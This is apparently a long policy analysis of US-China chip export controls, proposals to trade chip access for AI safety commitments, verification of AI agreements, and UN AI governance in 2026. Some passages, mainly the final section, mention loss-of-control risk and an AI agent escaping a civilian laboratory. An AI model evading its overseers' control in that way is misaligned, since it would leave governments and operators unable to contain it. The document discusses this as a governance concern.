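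China's public requests have focused on stopping new restrictions. In early June, the Commerce Department moved to close what it regarded as loopholes in its chip rules. A Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson asked the United States to end its "discriminatory measures" as soon as possible, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026). The ministry protested again in October, when the United States ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

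In Shenzhen in November, Xi asked both countries to "address each other's concerns" on trade. China's account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention chips. Xi may have been more specific in private, but China is keeping 600,000 H200 chips waiting at its border, so it is probably less interested in buying more of them than in knowing what the United States will restrict next.

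### The rule before the Shenzhen meeting

BIS issued its rule on remote access to chips on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met. The timing was provocative because the truce also rested on an unwritten bargain that the United States would hold off on new technology restrictions and China would keep exporting minerals (Stan, 2026, *China weighs response to US chip curbs before Trump summit*). Each government could now accuse the other of breaking the bargain.

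The next day China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and promised "necessary measures", as Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reported. The commerce ministry was more cautious, threatening countermeasures only if the United States insisted "on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

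Beijing could easily have retaliated by letting the pause on its gallium, germanium and antimony export ban expire on 27 November. Instead, Xi met Trump at the airport, a welcome he had not given any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). On 24 November the commerce ministry extended the pause to 27 January 2027. Analysts quoted in *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (Alaska Native News, 2026) thought the new date roughly matched the end of the truce.

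Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, explained this restraint in China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). She said Chinese officials blamed the rule on divisions inside the Trump administration and so had a reason to stay close to the president. China had won nothing on chips by then. The Shenzhen meeting produced no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). Beijing can still carry out its threat, and it may wait to see how strictly BIS treats overseas data centres after the February deadline.

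### What each side gave

| Case | What the United States gave | What China gave | AI safety commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva and Lima, 2024 | Nothing on chips | Nothing on minerals | Joint statement on nuclear weapons, not tied to chips |
| H20, summer 2025 | Permission to sell the H20 and chip-design software | Faster rare-earth licences | None |
| Busan truce, autumn 2025 | Pause in the affiliates rule; lower tariffs | Pauses in mineral controls; farm purchases | None |
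| H200, December 2025 | Permission to sell the H200 | Nothing announced; Nvidia gives up a share of revenue | None |
| Washington, September 2026 | Two more months of truce | Two more months of truce | AI dialogue and incident channel, with no published link to the truce |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Nothing on chips, after a new restriction | Longer pause in the minerals ban | Oral statements only |

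The September case comes closest to an exchange. Bessent and He Lifeng dealt with the truce and the AI talks in the same week, and either could have privately made progress on one a condition for progress on the other. But each government had its own reasons to want the incident channel, and neither has said it agreed to the channel in return for something else.

### Whether new controls stop the talks

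The United States and China have several times agreed to or held AI talks after new US chip restrictions, although some critics of the controls fear that each new one will end cooperation on AI safety. BIS tightened its chip rules on 17 October 2023, and four weeks later Xi agreed with Biden to hold government talks on AI. On 7 May 2024 the United States revoked licences that had let Intel and Qualcomm sell chips to Huawei, and the Geneva dialogue went ahead a week later. In 2026 the September talks took place despite the June restrictions, and the presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen three days after the remote-access rule.

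China has cancelled talks in protest, most clearly over Taiwan. In August 2022 it suspended climate and military talks after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island. In July 2024 it halted talks on nuclear arms control because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. China has usually responded to chip rules by restricting mineral exports, imposing tariffs or taking measures against American companies, which put more pressure on the United States than skipping a meeting about AI would.

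A more plausible claim is that the controls make the talks less useful without ending them. Discussion in Geneva quickly turned to export controls, and BIS's December 2024 rule cannot have improved the chances of a second round, though Trump's incoming team did not want one anyway.

The November rule could turn out to be a better example. It is still unclear whether the AI exchange promised for that month took place. If Chinese officials cancelled it because of the rule, that would be the best evidence yet that new controls obstruct safety talks. But neither government has said so, and five days after the summit Beijing extended the minerals pause, which suggests that it was trying to avoid a fight.

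### Whether controls bring China to the table

Supporters of the controls argue the opposite, that pressure makes Beijing negotiate. Garcia Herrero's comments partly support this. She thinks the latest restrictions mean Xi's team must "negotiate night and day" with friendly American officials before the December summit in Miami. The controls also give Chinese officials a reason to keep meeting people who can ease them.

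The timing does not fit well with the claim that tighter chip controls lead China to agree to AI talks. The United States tightened controls in the spring of 2025 by stopping H20 sales to China, but no AI safety talks followed, because the Trump administration did not want them. The two governments agreed to new talks in May 2026, after the United States had recently loosened its policy on the H200 and a month after Claude Mythos had alarmed both governments. The Woodside summit fits the claim better, since Xi agreed to AI talks there shortly after the United States tightened its chip rules, but the Americans had wanted those talks more than he did.

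American chip controls have more clearly brought China into trade negotiations, and Chinese controls have brought the United States into them too. In 2025 American officials traded away the H20 restriction and the affiliates rule because factories needed rare earths. This gives some support to the American theory, since each government moved when the other withheld something it badly needed. It also means that new American controls can lead to a bargain over minerals that leaves out AI safety.

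New controls do not always stop talks, since at least one meeting went ahead despite them. But there are too few cases to estimate how much a new rule raises the risk of a cancellation. Researchers would need many similar meetings, some held after new restrictions and some not, and no two of these meetings were alike. Different presidents held them, some of the measures were far harsher than others, and the danger from AI grew quickly between the first meeting and the last.

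Officials also choose when to publish rules. The Straits Times reported shortly before the September summit that the United States was considering limits on remote access to chips, but BIS did not issue the rule until eight weeks after the report. If the administration delayed the rule to protect Xi's visit to Washington, it may have avoided a case in which issuing a rule would have gone badly. Trump and Xi also both wanted calm relations during the 2026 meetings, so those meetings are a poor guide to how Beijing would respond to a new chip rule if either president no longer wanted calm.

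## How trading chip access for AI commitments would change incentives

The United States has given China access to chips in return for minerals and money, but never openly for promises about AI. Some specialists think it should consider a deal in which it would allow China more or better chips, and China would accept limits on its AI developers that it would otherwise refuse. Making agreement on one issue depend on a concession on another is called linkage. It can produce a deal where separate talks would fail, but only if each government can detect cheating by the other and still has something to withhold in response.

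### Why governments link issues

When two governments each want something the other could provide without giving up much, both can gain from a trade, even if neither would act for nothing. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, applied this idea from the economics of exchange to diplomacy. They also observed that most well-known linkage proposals at the time seemed instead to be attempts by a country with the upper hand in one area to get its way in another.

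President Richard Nixon used linkage this way against Japan. The United States still governed Okinawa, and he tied its return to Japanese limits on textile exports. He had similar leverage over Taiwan, Hong Kong and South Korea, which also sold textiles to the United States, but refused to mix security and trade in dealing with them.

Haas (1980), in *Why Collaborate?*, focused more on what governments know. As their knowledge and aims change, they redefine what an issue includes and may start to link subjects they used to treat separately. Haas distinguished tactical linkage, in which a government ties unrelated subjects together for leverage, from substantive linkage, in which governments see a real connection between them. A Chinese request for chips in return for limits on open-weight models would be tactical. The link would become substantive if both governments came to believe that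 large amounts of compute make models dangerous, but it would then be odd to offer more compute in exchange for safety commitments.

Haas also thought that negotiators could combine issues too early. His example was the UN talks on the law of the sea, where he thought the subjects had little in common except water. *Issue linkage in the Law of the Sea* (2011), a blog post, quotes this example and strongly disagrees with him.

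The zone of possible agreement is the range of terms that both sides would accept. Adding an issue can create or widen this zone, but it can also shrink or destroy it, according to *Negotiation arithmetic* (Sebenius, 1983). Export controls probably shrank or destroyed the zone in Geneva in 2024. *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* (Carraro and Marchiori, 2004) notes that linking issues also makes negotiating harder. *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations* (2001) found, in a model of trade and pollution, that requiring countries to settle several issues together sometimes made cooperation more viable and sometimes made no difference.

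### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. They have no unit, and only their relative sizes matter.

Suppose China could adopt a safeguard under which its developers test advanced models for hacking ability and do not publish the weights of the most dangerous ones. China would lose 4 points, mainly from losing users and releasing models more slowly, and the United States would gain 6, because its banks and hospitals would face fewer attacks. The United States could give Chinese companies access to a set number of advanced chips for a year. The United States would lose 4 points, because its lead would shrink, and China would gain 7.

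| | Result for China | Result for the United States |
|---|---|---|
| China adopts the safeguard, with no chip access | −4 | +6 |
| The United States gives chip access, with no safeguard | +7 | −4 |
| Both | +3 | +2 |

In separate talks, neither government acts, because each would lose 4 and get nothing in return. If each agrees to act on the condition that the other does too, China gains 3 and the United States gains 2.

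### Changing one assumption at a time

**Cheating.** Suppose China can take the chip access and secretly skip the safeguard, which saves it 4. If American officials find out, China loses a year of access, worth 7. If the probability of detection is p, China does better by complying only when

7p > 4, so p > 4/7, or about 57 per cent.

This assumes that China has to keep the safeguard during the year without access. If the penalty instead suspended the whole deal for a year, China would lose only its net gain of 3. Cheating saves China 4, so even certain detection would not deter it from cheating. With a two-year suspension, China would lose 6, which would be enough to deter cheating if the chance of detection were above two in three.

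**Chips that the United States can't take back.** If the United States has sold China the chips outright, China keeps the 7 whether or not it complies, so the penalty disappears and better detection makes no difference. In practice the United States could refuse to sell more chips, but that threat would be weak if China had already bought most of what it wanted.

**American withdrawal.** China also has to consider whether the United States will keep its side of the deal. Suppose China adopts the safeguard but thinks the United States will withdraw access anyway, with probability q. China's expected gain is

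7(1 − q) − 4,

which is negative if q is above 3/7, or about 43 per cent. China would then refuse the deal.

Chinese officials have reason to think that probability is high. The United States reversed its decision on the H20 within about three months, and a new president or Congress could reverse any promise. MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, reported that a scandal at Nvidia had revived support in both parties for tighter controls. In mid-November the Senate's version of the annual defence bill contained one measure to give Congress power over advanced chip exports and another to make companies track their chips.

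An unreliable promise also makes cheating harder to deter. If China sees a one-in-four chance of losing access whatever it does, that access is worth only 5.25 to it on average. The chance of detection must then exceed 76 per cent to deter China from cheating.

As Huawei's chips improve, access to American ones is worth less to China. If the value fell from 7 to 5, China would gain only 1 from the deal, and the United States would need an 80 per cent chance of catching it cheating. At 4 or below, China would gain nothing and have no reason to make the deal. The value may already be lower than American officials assume, since Beijing has let in so few of the licensed H200s. MacCarthy thinks the Chinese authorities would rather accept weaker chips for a time than depend permanently on the United States.

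Suppose the safeguard also protects Chinese banks, and this is worth 5 to China. China would then adopt it without being offered chip access, and the United States would get its benefit of 6 without giving anything up. If the United States granted chip access anyway, its net gain would be only 2, and China would have a reason to hold back the next useful safeguard until someone offered it something in return.

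American officials cannot be sure whether China would adopt a safeguard without getting chip access in return. By these numbers, trading chip access gives the United States a gain of 2, while refusing gives it 6 if China adopts the safeguard anyway and nothing if it doesn't. The United States should therefore refuse if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that China would adopt the safeguard anyway. The chance may well be that high for some safeguards. MiniMax, for example, held back part of its M4 model with no known American concession in return.

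### What the numbers leave out

The example assumes the safeguard is worth 6 to the United States however many chips China receives. But Chinese developers could use the extra compute to train more capable models or run more agents, which would add to the danger the safeguard is meant to reduce. If this cut the safeguard's net benefit to 3, the United States would lose 1 from the deal. China would face some of the added danger too.

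Chips are an odd thing to offer in exchange for safety. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) suggests deciding what to share with a rival by comparing how much it improves safety with how much it improves capability. The United States would probably want even an adversary to adopt a technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable. Chips fail this test because a developer can use them for anything. Research on controlling models comes much closer to passing. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) recommends that both countries publish such research, and argues that the United States might benefit from publishing some of its own even if China did not. But the United States would gain little by offering this research in a trade, since China would receive it anyway.

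The example also treats each country as a single actor. In the United States, Nvidia would gain from sales to China, but AI developers that are short of compute would have to compete with Chinese buyers for chips and memory. The US government also has a financial interest. Bauerle Danzman (2026) recounts in *A Strategy of Extraction* that Trump first asked for 20 per cent of Nvidia's revenue from sales to China and settled for 15 after negotiating with the company's chief executive. If the government takes a share of each sale, it loses money whenever it stops sales to punish a violation, which makes its threat to stop them less believable.

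Chinese leaders may care more about the customers Huawei would lose than about what Chinese internet companies would gain. If so, they value chip access less than the companies' orders suggest.

Allies would also want a say. The Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan have given up sales because the United States told them that China's access to advanced chips was a security threat. They might be less willing to keep giving up those sales if Washington then traded that access for a concession it wanted from China.

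### Four ways to design a trade

The example shows why the form of chip access matters as much as the amount. The United States could sell chips, rent out compute that it can cut off, or relax its controls in stages. It could also accept limits on its own AI development instead of providing chips.

| Design | American response to a violation | China's main worry | What the other side could check |
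|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Stop future shipments | Losing later supplies, spare parts or software | How many chips arrived and, with tracking, where they are |
| Revocable remote compute | Cut off access at once | Dependence, and the safety of its data and models | Who the customer is and how much compute it uses |
| Staged relief | Withhold the next stage | The United States stopping halfway | Whether China has completed each step |
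| Joint limits | End its own restraint | Permanent second place | Large training runs at known sites in both countries |

Selling chips is the simplest design, but it provides the weakest penalty for breaking a commitment. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes limiting what the United States gives up by matching the quality of exported chips to that of China's own. The United States would aim for a steady advantage in compute instead of the largest possible one. It would also have to limit the number of chips sold, because Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, and enough older chips can together provide substantial computing power. However, the closer the exported chips are in quality to Huawei's, the less China will give up for them.

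The United States could cut off remote access to chips without having to take any chips back. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, Chris McGuire pointed out that stopping chip exports would take a few years to have its full effect, whereas an American cloud company could shut out Chinese customers immediately. The host, Sebastian Mallaby, asked how the company would identify Chinese customers, since a developer could use a front company. An agreement could require Chinese developers to register under their own names, and they would have a reason to comply if registration gave them better access.

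But remote compute would increase China's dependence on the United States, which makes it attractive to Washington and unattractive to Beijing. MacCarthy says Chinese authorities already see American chips as a vulnerability that the United States could exploit at any time. A Chinese company would also have to keep its most valuable models on foreign servers. The United States would need to change its policy too, because its November 2026 rule restricts this kind of access.

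Staged relief limits how much either side can lose. If the two governments divided the invented deal into four equal stages, each would give up 1 per stage. China would gain 0.75 from each completed stage and the United States 0.5. If one side stopped after receiving the other's first step, the other would lose only 1. Staging would ease the fear of American withdrawal, but it wouldn't solve the problem of the last stage, after which the United States would have no more relief to withhold. Some safeguards are also hard to divide into stages, since a developer either publishes a model's weights or doesn't.

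Under joint limits, each country would restrain its own AI development in exchange for the other's restraint. *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* proposes limits that would apply only when models came close to posing a global threat. A network of AI safety institutes, including a Chinese one, would judge whether models were safe. Both countries would govern compute on equal terms, replacing the current American controls. This design has a considerable advantage over the other three because it doesn't offer more of the technology that causes the danger in exchange for safety.

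The main difficulty in trading chip access for AI commitments is deciding what each country would be allowed to do. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept an agreement to slow AI development that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten severe trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. Bessent described the problem from the American side on 8 September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Each side could accept a limit if it believed the other would keep to it, so a deal depends heavily on verification.

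### What inspectors could check

Inspectors would have three technical jobs, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats separately. They would have to find out where the chips are, check that nobody was using known chips for a forbidden training run, and confirm that safety test results were genuine, since a company could test a harmless model and release a different one.

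For example, if a company in Shenzhen declared a data centre with 20,000 chips, inspectors could count the chips and compare their serial numbers with sales records. Sensors could then record how heavily the chips were used. A large training run uses thousands of chips together for weeks, while serving customers usually uses them less evenly. If the records looked suspicious, inspectors could ask the company to repeat part of the declared work and compare the results. They could also ask for a digital fingerprint of the model the company had tested and check that it matched the model the company was running.

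*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes more than 20 verification mechanisms, including sensors on AI chips that would help account for compute. It groups them into six layers, each able to cover the main verification tasks. Some checks would miss systems that a government never announces, such as those it uses for cyberattacks or unsafe research. Inspectors could also verify every declared chip and still undercount a country's compute if smugglers had supplied a secret data centre or Huawei had made unreported chips.

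Verification is also a political problem, because the hardware that would show whether China was complying might reveal trade secrets or help an enemy find targets. Beijing was suspicious even of the H20, so it would probably object to American tracking devices in its data centres. The two countries could design and inspect the devices together, but that would take time.

These difficulties are much smaller for some commitments than others. If China promised that its companies would not publish the weights of certain models, anyone could see a violation as soon as it happened, but it would be too late to prevent the damage because users would already have copied the model. A promise about how companies use models internally would be far harder to check, and it might matter more after the Hugging Face breach.

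Under joint limits, the United States would need to open its own laboratories to some of the same checks as Chinese ones. In a post that the Center for American Progress discusses, Chinese state television asked why the United States should seek limits on Chinese models before submitting American companies to outside audits. An Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028, so the United States could soon offer part of what the broadcaster requested.

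### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) is the best-known plan for using chip access to govern AI. O'Keefe, who used to work at OpenAI, named it after "Atoms for Peace", President Dwight Eisenhower's 1953 speech on sharing the benefits of nuclear technology while controlling its dangers.

Member countries would make three commitments. They would regulate their own frontier developers to prevent catastrophes. Those that gained most from AI would share the benefits with others, for example through cash, computing capacity or cheaper access to models. Members would also work together to stop outsiders developing the most dangerous systems, partly by withholding chips and cloud computing. Sharing the benefits would compensate members for the cost of regulation, and export controls would prevent outsiders from undercutting them.

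An international organisation would set standards, and each country would write them into its own law. Experts from the organisation, other members and national intelligence services would look for violations. A country that broke the rules could lose its membership and its access to chips.

This is linkage among many countries, and O'Keefe recognises that a member could accept compute or model weights, break its promises and leave with what it had received. O'Keefe therefore wants benefits that help the recipient but are of little use to a country that defects. Access to a model through a cloud service meets this aim better than a shipment of chips, because others can cut it off. For the same reason, a country may hesitate to make its hospitals and public services depend on such access.

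O'Keefe planned to build the group around the United States and its democratic allies, without China in the original core. Together, these countries contributed more than 90 per cent of the value of the semiconductor supply chain. He warned that the plan would be much weaker if China succeeded in making its own advanced chips and did not join. Excluding China could give members leverage in the meantime, but it would also give Beijing another reason to build an independent supply chain.

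### The comparison with nuclear weapons

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty is the closest precedent for trading technology for restraint. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, the treaty protects their right to peaceful nuclear technology and encourages others to share it. The five countries it recognises as nuclear powers, including the United States and China, promise to pursue disarmament.

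People use the nuclear comparison in two ways. In one, China is like a country without nuclear weapons, so it would receive chips and leave the most powerful AI to the United States. Beijing would almost certainly refuse. Mallaby, a journalist and fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, instead sees the United States and China as the two leading powers, with a shared interest in keeping dangerous AI from criminals and terrorists. He told The Wire China that Washington made nuclear agreements with Moscow even though it did not trust Soviet leaders. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* adds that the United States and the Soviet Union were also competing to sell nuclear power to developing countries.

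Jack Goldsmith, a law professor at Harvard, objected to Mallaby that negotiators would find it much harder to tell harmful AI from useful AI than a nuclear weapon from a civilian reactor. O'Keefe makes a similar point about chips, which have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium. An inspector who finds 10,000 AI chips has to ask what they are for, whereas weapons-grade uranium in a secret factory is alarming in itself.

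Nuclear history also shows the danger of supplying technology that can't be recovered. In 1974 India, which had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Suppliers responded by tightening their export rules and could refuse India further help, but they could not take back the plutonium or the knowledge it had gained.

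Cold War cooperation did not always require concessions, however. McGuire, who once worked on arms control with Russia, told Mallaby that the Americans had quietly cooperated with the Russians on locks that prevent anyone from using a stolen nuclear weapon. Each country wanted the other's weapons to be secure, so neither had to offer anything in return for the other's agreement. The same could be true of a method for keeping AI agents inside a test environment.

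### The case for keeping chips and safety separate

People who disagree about export controls often agree that the controls should stay out of the safety talks. MacCarthy thinks the controls mainly push China towards self-sufficiency, while McGuire wants to close every gap in them. MacCarthy and Schonander oppose any US offer of better chips in return for Chinese limits on open-weight models. They also say Washington should not use safety talks to hold back Chinese AI, which is a fair concession to Beijing's suspicions.

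Sheehan objects that offering chips can't make another government genuinely concerned about AI safety. AI systems change quickly, so a developer has to keep looking for new dangers and improving its safeguards. If China did this only to obtain chips, it would have an incentive to do the minimum. Singer also rejects a "chips for safety" deal, though he thinks China's growing investment in safety research has made serious talks more likely to succeed than in 2024. If he is right about China's growing concern, the United States has less need to offer chips in return for commitments.

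*How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, by McGuire, makes a tougher case for keeping chip controls separate from AI talks. McGuire argues that China sees safety talks as a way to get technology and close the gap with the United States, and that nobody could verify an agreement reached now. He sees three ways to change Beijing's incentives. The United States could loosen its controls and hope China cooperates, wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis, or tighten its controls until China wants limits on American AI. He prefers the last and thinks it could extend the American lead from eight months to 18 to 24 months.

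McGuire would keep chips off the agenda but still use them as leverage. In Tollison and Willett's terms, his strategy looks more like extending American power from one area to another than separating the issues. It could work if a frightened China decided that limits on both countries were better than falling further behind. But the United States would then have less reason to accept its own limits, and China might respond by hiding its research or restricting minerals again. McGuire's confidence that China would comply also depends on American AI becoming good enough to catch violations, and nobody has shown that it will.

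Another argument for tighter controls, which doesn't depend on threats, is that a closer race would push companies in both countries to release models sooner and make both governments reluctant to regulate. Anthropic has made this argument, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. It is plausible, though Anthropic would also benefit from weaker Chinese competitors. Triolo replied that publicly treating Chinese progress as illegitimate would make technical cooperation harder.

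### The case for a trade

Mallaby used to support the chip controls but now says that loosening them would be worth considering if China agreed to stop its companies from releasing open-weight models with Claude Mythos's hacking ability. He thinks the controls slow China only a little, while such models would help criminals everywhere.

He also argues that offering chip access could change what China does, even if China has its own reasons to restrict dangerous models. Beijing might keep such a model from Chinese users but allow companies to release it abroad, where most of the damage would fall on other countries. China has much less reason of its own to prevent this.

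His evidence about Chinese attitudes is limited to about 30 conversations during an eight-day trip, and his translator warned him that the Communist Party had little interest in anything but faster development. But the argument for a trade doesn't require China to care deeply about safety, because offering chip access is most useful when a government would not act for its own reasons.

Trading chip access for a commitment makes most sense when the commitment is burdensome for China, valuable to others and easy to check. A limit on releasing dangerous open-weight models could meet all three conditions. The offer of chip access is the weaker part of Mallaby's proposal, because Beijing has restricted imports of chips that Washington already allows and has good reason to doubt that access would last. China might value a promise of no new restrictions more than another shipment of H200s, but an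 American president would find that promise even harder to guarantee.

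## What the United Nations can do, and whether it should be the main forum

The United Nations can collect evidence about AI, agree on principles and let every country state its views. Only its Security Council can make rules that governments must obey, and the United States and China can each veto them. China wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. The United States rejects that idea, although American diplomats led the UN's first resolution on AI and the Trump administration still sends officials to UN meetings about it.

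### Which UN bodies can bind governments

| | Who decides | What it produces | Does it bind governments? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly | 193 member states, with one vote each | Resolutions | No |
| Global Digital Compact | All member states, at a summit in September 2024 | Shared commitments on digital technology, including AI | No |
| Scientific Panel | 40 experts, whom the General Assembly appoints | A yearly report and shorter briefs | No |
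| Global Dialogue | Nobody votes; two ambassadors chair the discussion | A public debate and the chairs' summary | No |
| Security Council | 15 member states, five of them with a veto | Briefings, statements and resolutions | Only through a binding resolution |

The General Assembly can create UN bodies and tell them what to do, but it can only make recommendations to governments, however large the majority. It adopts many resolutions without a vote, which means no country objected strongly enough to ask for one. In December 2024 the Assembly voted by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for further talks on weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. Almost two years later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, was still telling the Security Council that "killer robots must have no place in our future", according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

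A Security Council resolution needs nine votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. Most of the Council's binding decisions concern a particular war or country, but it has sometimes ordered every government to change its laws. Resolution 1373, passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, required governments to stop the financing of terrorism. Resolution 1540, from 2004, required them to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state groups.

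The Council could in principle do the same for terrorists' use of AI, which both Washington and Beijing say they want to prevent. But even mild wording can take a long time to agree on. In September 2026 the Council's members were due to adopt their first joint statement on terrorism in five years. Global Issues reported that the talks had been tense, partly because of new language about technology.

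### The American and Chinese resolutions of 2024

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, 78/265, on 21 March 2024. The Biden administration had drafted it and spent months collecting support. *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*, a UK government speech to the Security Council that December, cited the resolution as an example of American leadership in governing AI.

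China followed with resolution 78/311 on 1 July 2024. Neither text went to a vote, and each country co-sponsored the other's. Both resolutions cover only civilian AI.

The American resolution is mainly about making AI "safe, secure and trustworthy". It encourages governments and companies to look for risks before putting a system into use, and to stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law. It also calls on richer countries to help poorer ones gain access to the technology. The Chinese resolution focuses on that last goal, which it seeks to advance through training, shared knowledge and cooperation between developing countries. It also calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI.

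That phrase resembles China's complaint about chip export controls, but the resolution doesn't mention chips or the United States. American diplomats could support it without changing any policy, and five months later BIS restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China. China could also easily support the passage on human rights in the American resolution, since no UN body would check how Chinese police use AI. The two resolutions show that the governments can agree on general aims, but they are poor evidence that either government would accept a rule restricting its own actions.

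### The vote on the Scientific Panel

The Global Digital Compact, a broad agreement that also covers internet access and data, committed governments to creating a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI but left the details for later. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the UN General Assembly established the panel on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325, after broad consultations and negotiations between governments. No country asked for a vote, including the United States, where Trump had been back in office for seven months.

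Under the resolution, the secretary-general proposes 40 experts and the Assembly appoints them for three years. They serve as individuals, and no more than two may have the same nationality.

When Guterres put forward his list of experts in February 2026, the Assembly approved it by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote. China, Russia and many American allies voted in favour. The list included two American and two Chinese experts.

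The American delegate said that the panel went well beyond the UN's mandate and competence, and that the UN should not dictate how countries govern AI. She said the United States would not give authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. She also said the UN had not been open about how it chose the panel's members.

This is a strong reaction to a panel that can only write reports, but scientific advice can lead to rules. Governments set up the UN's climate panel in 1988, and its first report, in 1990, helped lead to a climate treaty in 1992. The US administration wants no global regulation of AI, so it has some reason to oppose even an advisory panel. But by voting no, it gave up some influence over a body that nearly all its allies support and that will exist anyway.

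### The Panel's first report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026. The panel's main warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It also says that policymakers need evidence before they act, but that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late.

According to Tanner and colleagues' summary, the panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle is doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling the agents lag behind. The panel also documents links between chatbots that flatter their users and severe harm to mental health. It argues that, besides access to AI, poorer countries lack the engineers, infrastructure and public officials they would need to influence how others build it.

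UN News introduced the Geneva meeting that followed under a headline about warnings of "catastrophic harm". The phrase matters politically because the White House treats such talk as ideological, and a UN source gives it a respectability that a company's warning lacks. The panel's central finding, that capabilities are growing faster than safeguards, is easier to defend than any forecast of catastrophe. If that finding is right, governments have a problem whether the worst outcome is a wave of fraud or something much larger.

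Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, lead the panel. They made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence.

A week after publication, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues argued in Tech Policy Press that the preliminary report did not establish the panel's independence. Independence is hard to prove for any such panel. Governments choose the members, if only by approving a list, and AI companies hold much of the information the panel needs. Its members also have careers and opinions of their own. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bengio, the panel's co-chair, told the Council in September that governments should license frontier AI. Many other experts share that view, but his advocacy makes it harder to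 present the panel as a neutral source of evidence.

The panel could reduce these doubts fairly easily by publishing its members' financial interests, recording where the members disagree and explaining which claims rest on data that only a company has seen. These steps would not win over a government that objects to the UN having any role.

### The Geneva Dialogue

Five days after the report came out, representatives of all 193 member states met companies, researchers and campaigners in Geneva for the first session of the Global Dialogue. The United Nations describes the dialogue as a platform for discussing cooperation and sharing good practice. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired it, and the two-day programme covered AI's opportunities, the divide between countries, safety, and human rights and oversight.

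The organisers had spent six months on consultations and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments' top priority was capacity-building (the skills, computers and institutions a country needs to use AI), while most other groups put safety first.

A health ministry in a poor country may have nobody who knows how to buy or run a frontier model, and it cannot make one safer. A university researcher or campaigner is more likely to be thinking about what the leading companies will build next. The two priorities overlap more than a ranking suggests, because a government without trained staff cannot check whether a model it buys is reliable or respond when an AI agent breaks into its computers. A programme that trained officials to test models would help with both.

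The European Commission's representative said credible, independent science was needed and warned against a race to the bottom. Guterres called for a global system of governance, a pledge on children's safety and guaranteed access for developing countries. The United States took part only at working level, sending a White House adviser. This let it attend without implying that the meeting had any authority, but it also meant that nobody with the power to change American policy heard what the other governments wanted.

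Participants in a later discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise were fairly positive. More than one considered Geneva the first real opportunity for developing countries to shape AI governance, but others found the debate abstract and could not see where it would lead.

The Dialogue may not last. The Assembly has authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027, whereas the panel has a three-year mandate. Guterres, who has promoted both, leaves office at the end of 2026. If the Dialogue lapsed, the panel would still write reports, but governments would lose the main meeting where they are supposed to discuss them.

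### How the Security Council came to discuss runaway AI

The UN Security Council first met on AI in July 2023, under a British chair. China said the technology should not become a "runaway horse", while the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people, as ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence* reported. The American position has changed more than the Chinese one since then. At the next big debate, in September 2025, speakers called AI a "double-edged sword", according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. But Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, was mainly worried about international control of AI.

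The next day, the Assembly held an event to launch the Global Dialogue. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* noted that it dealt with AI's social, economic and scientific effects and left out military ones. Loss of control doesn't fit neatly into this split between the two bodies, because an AI agent that escapes from a civilian laboratory can cause an international crisis.

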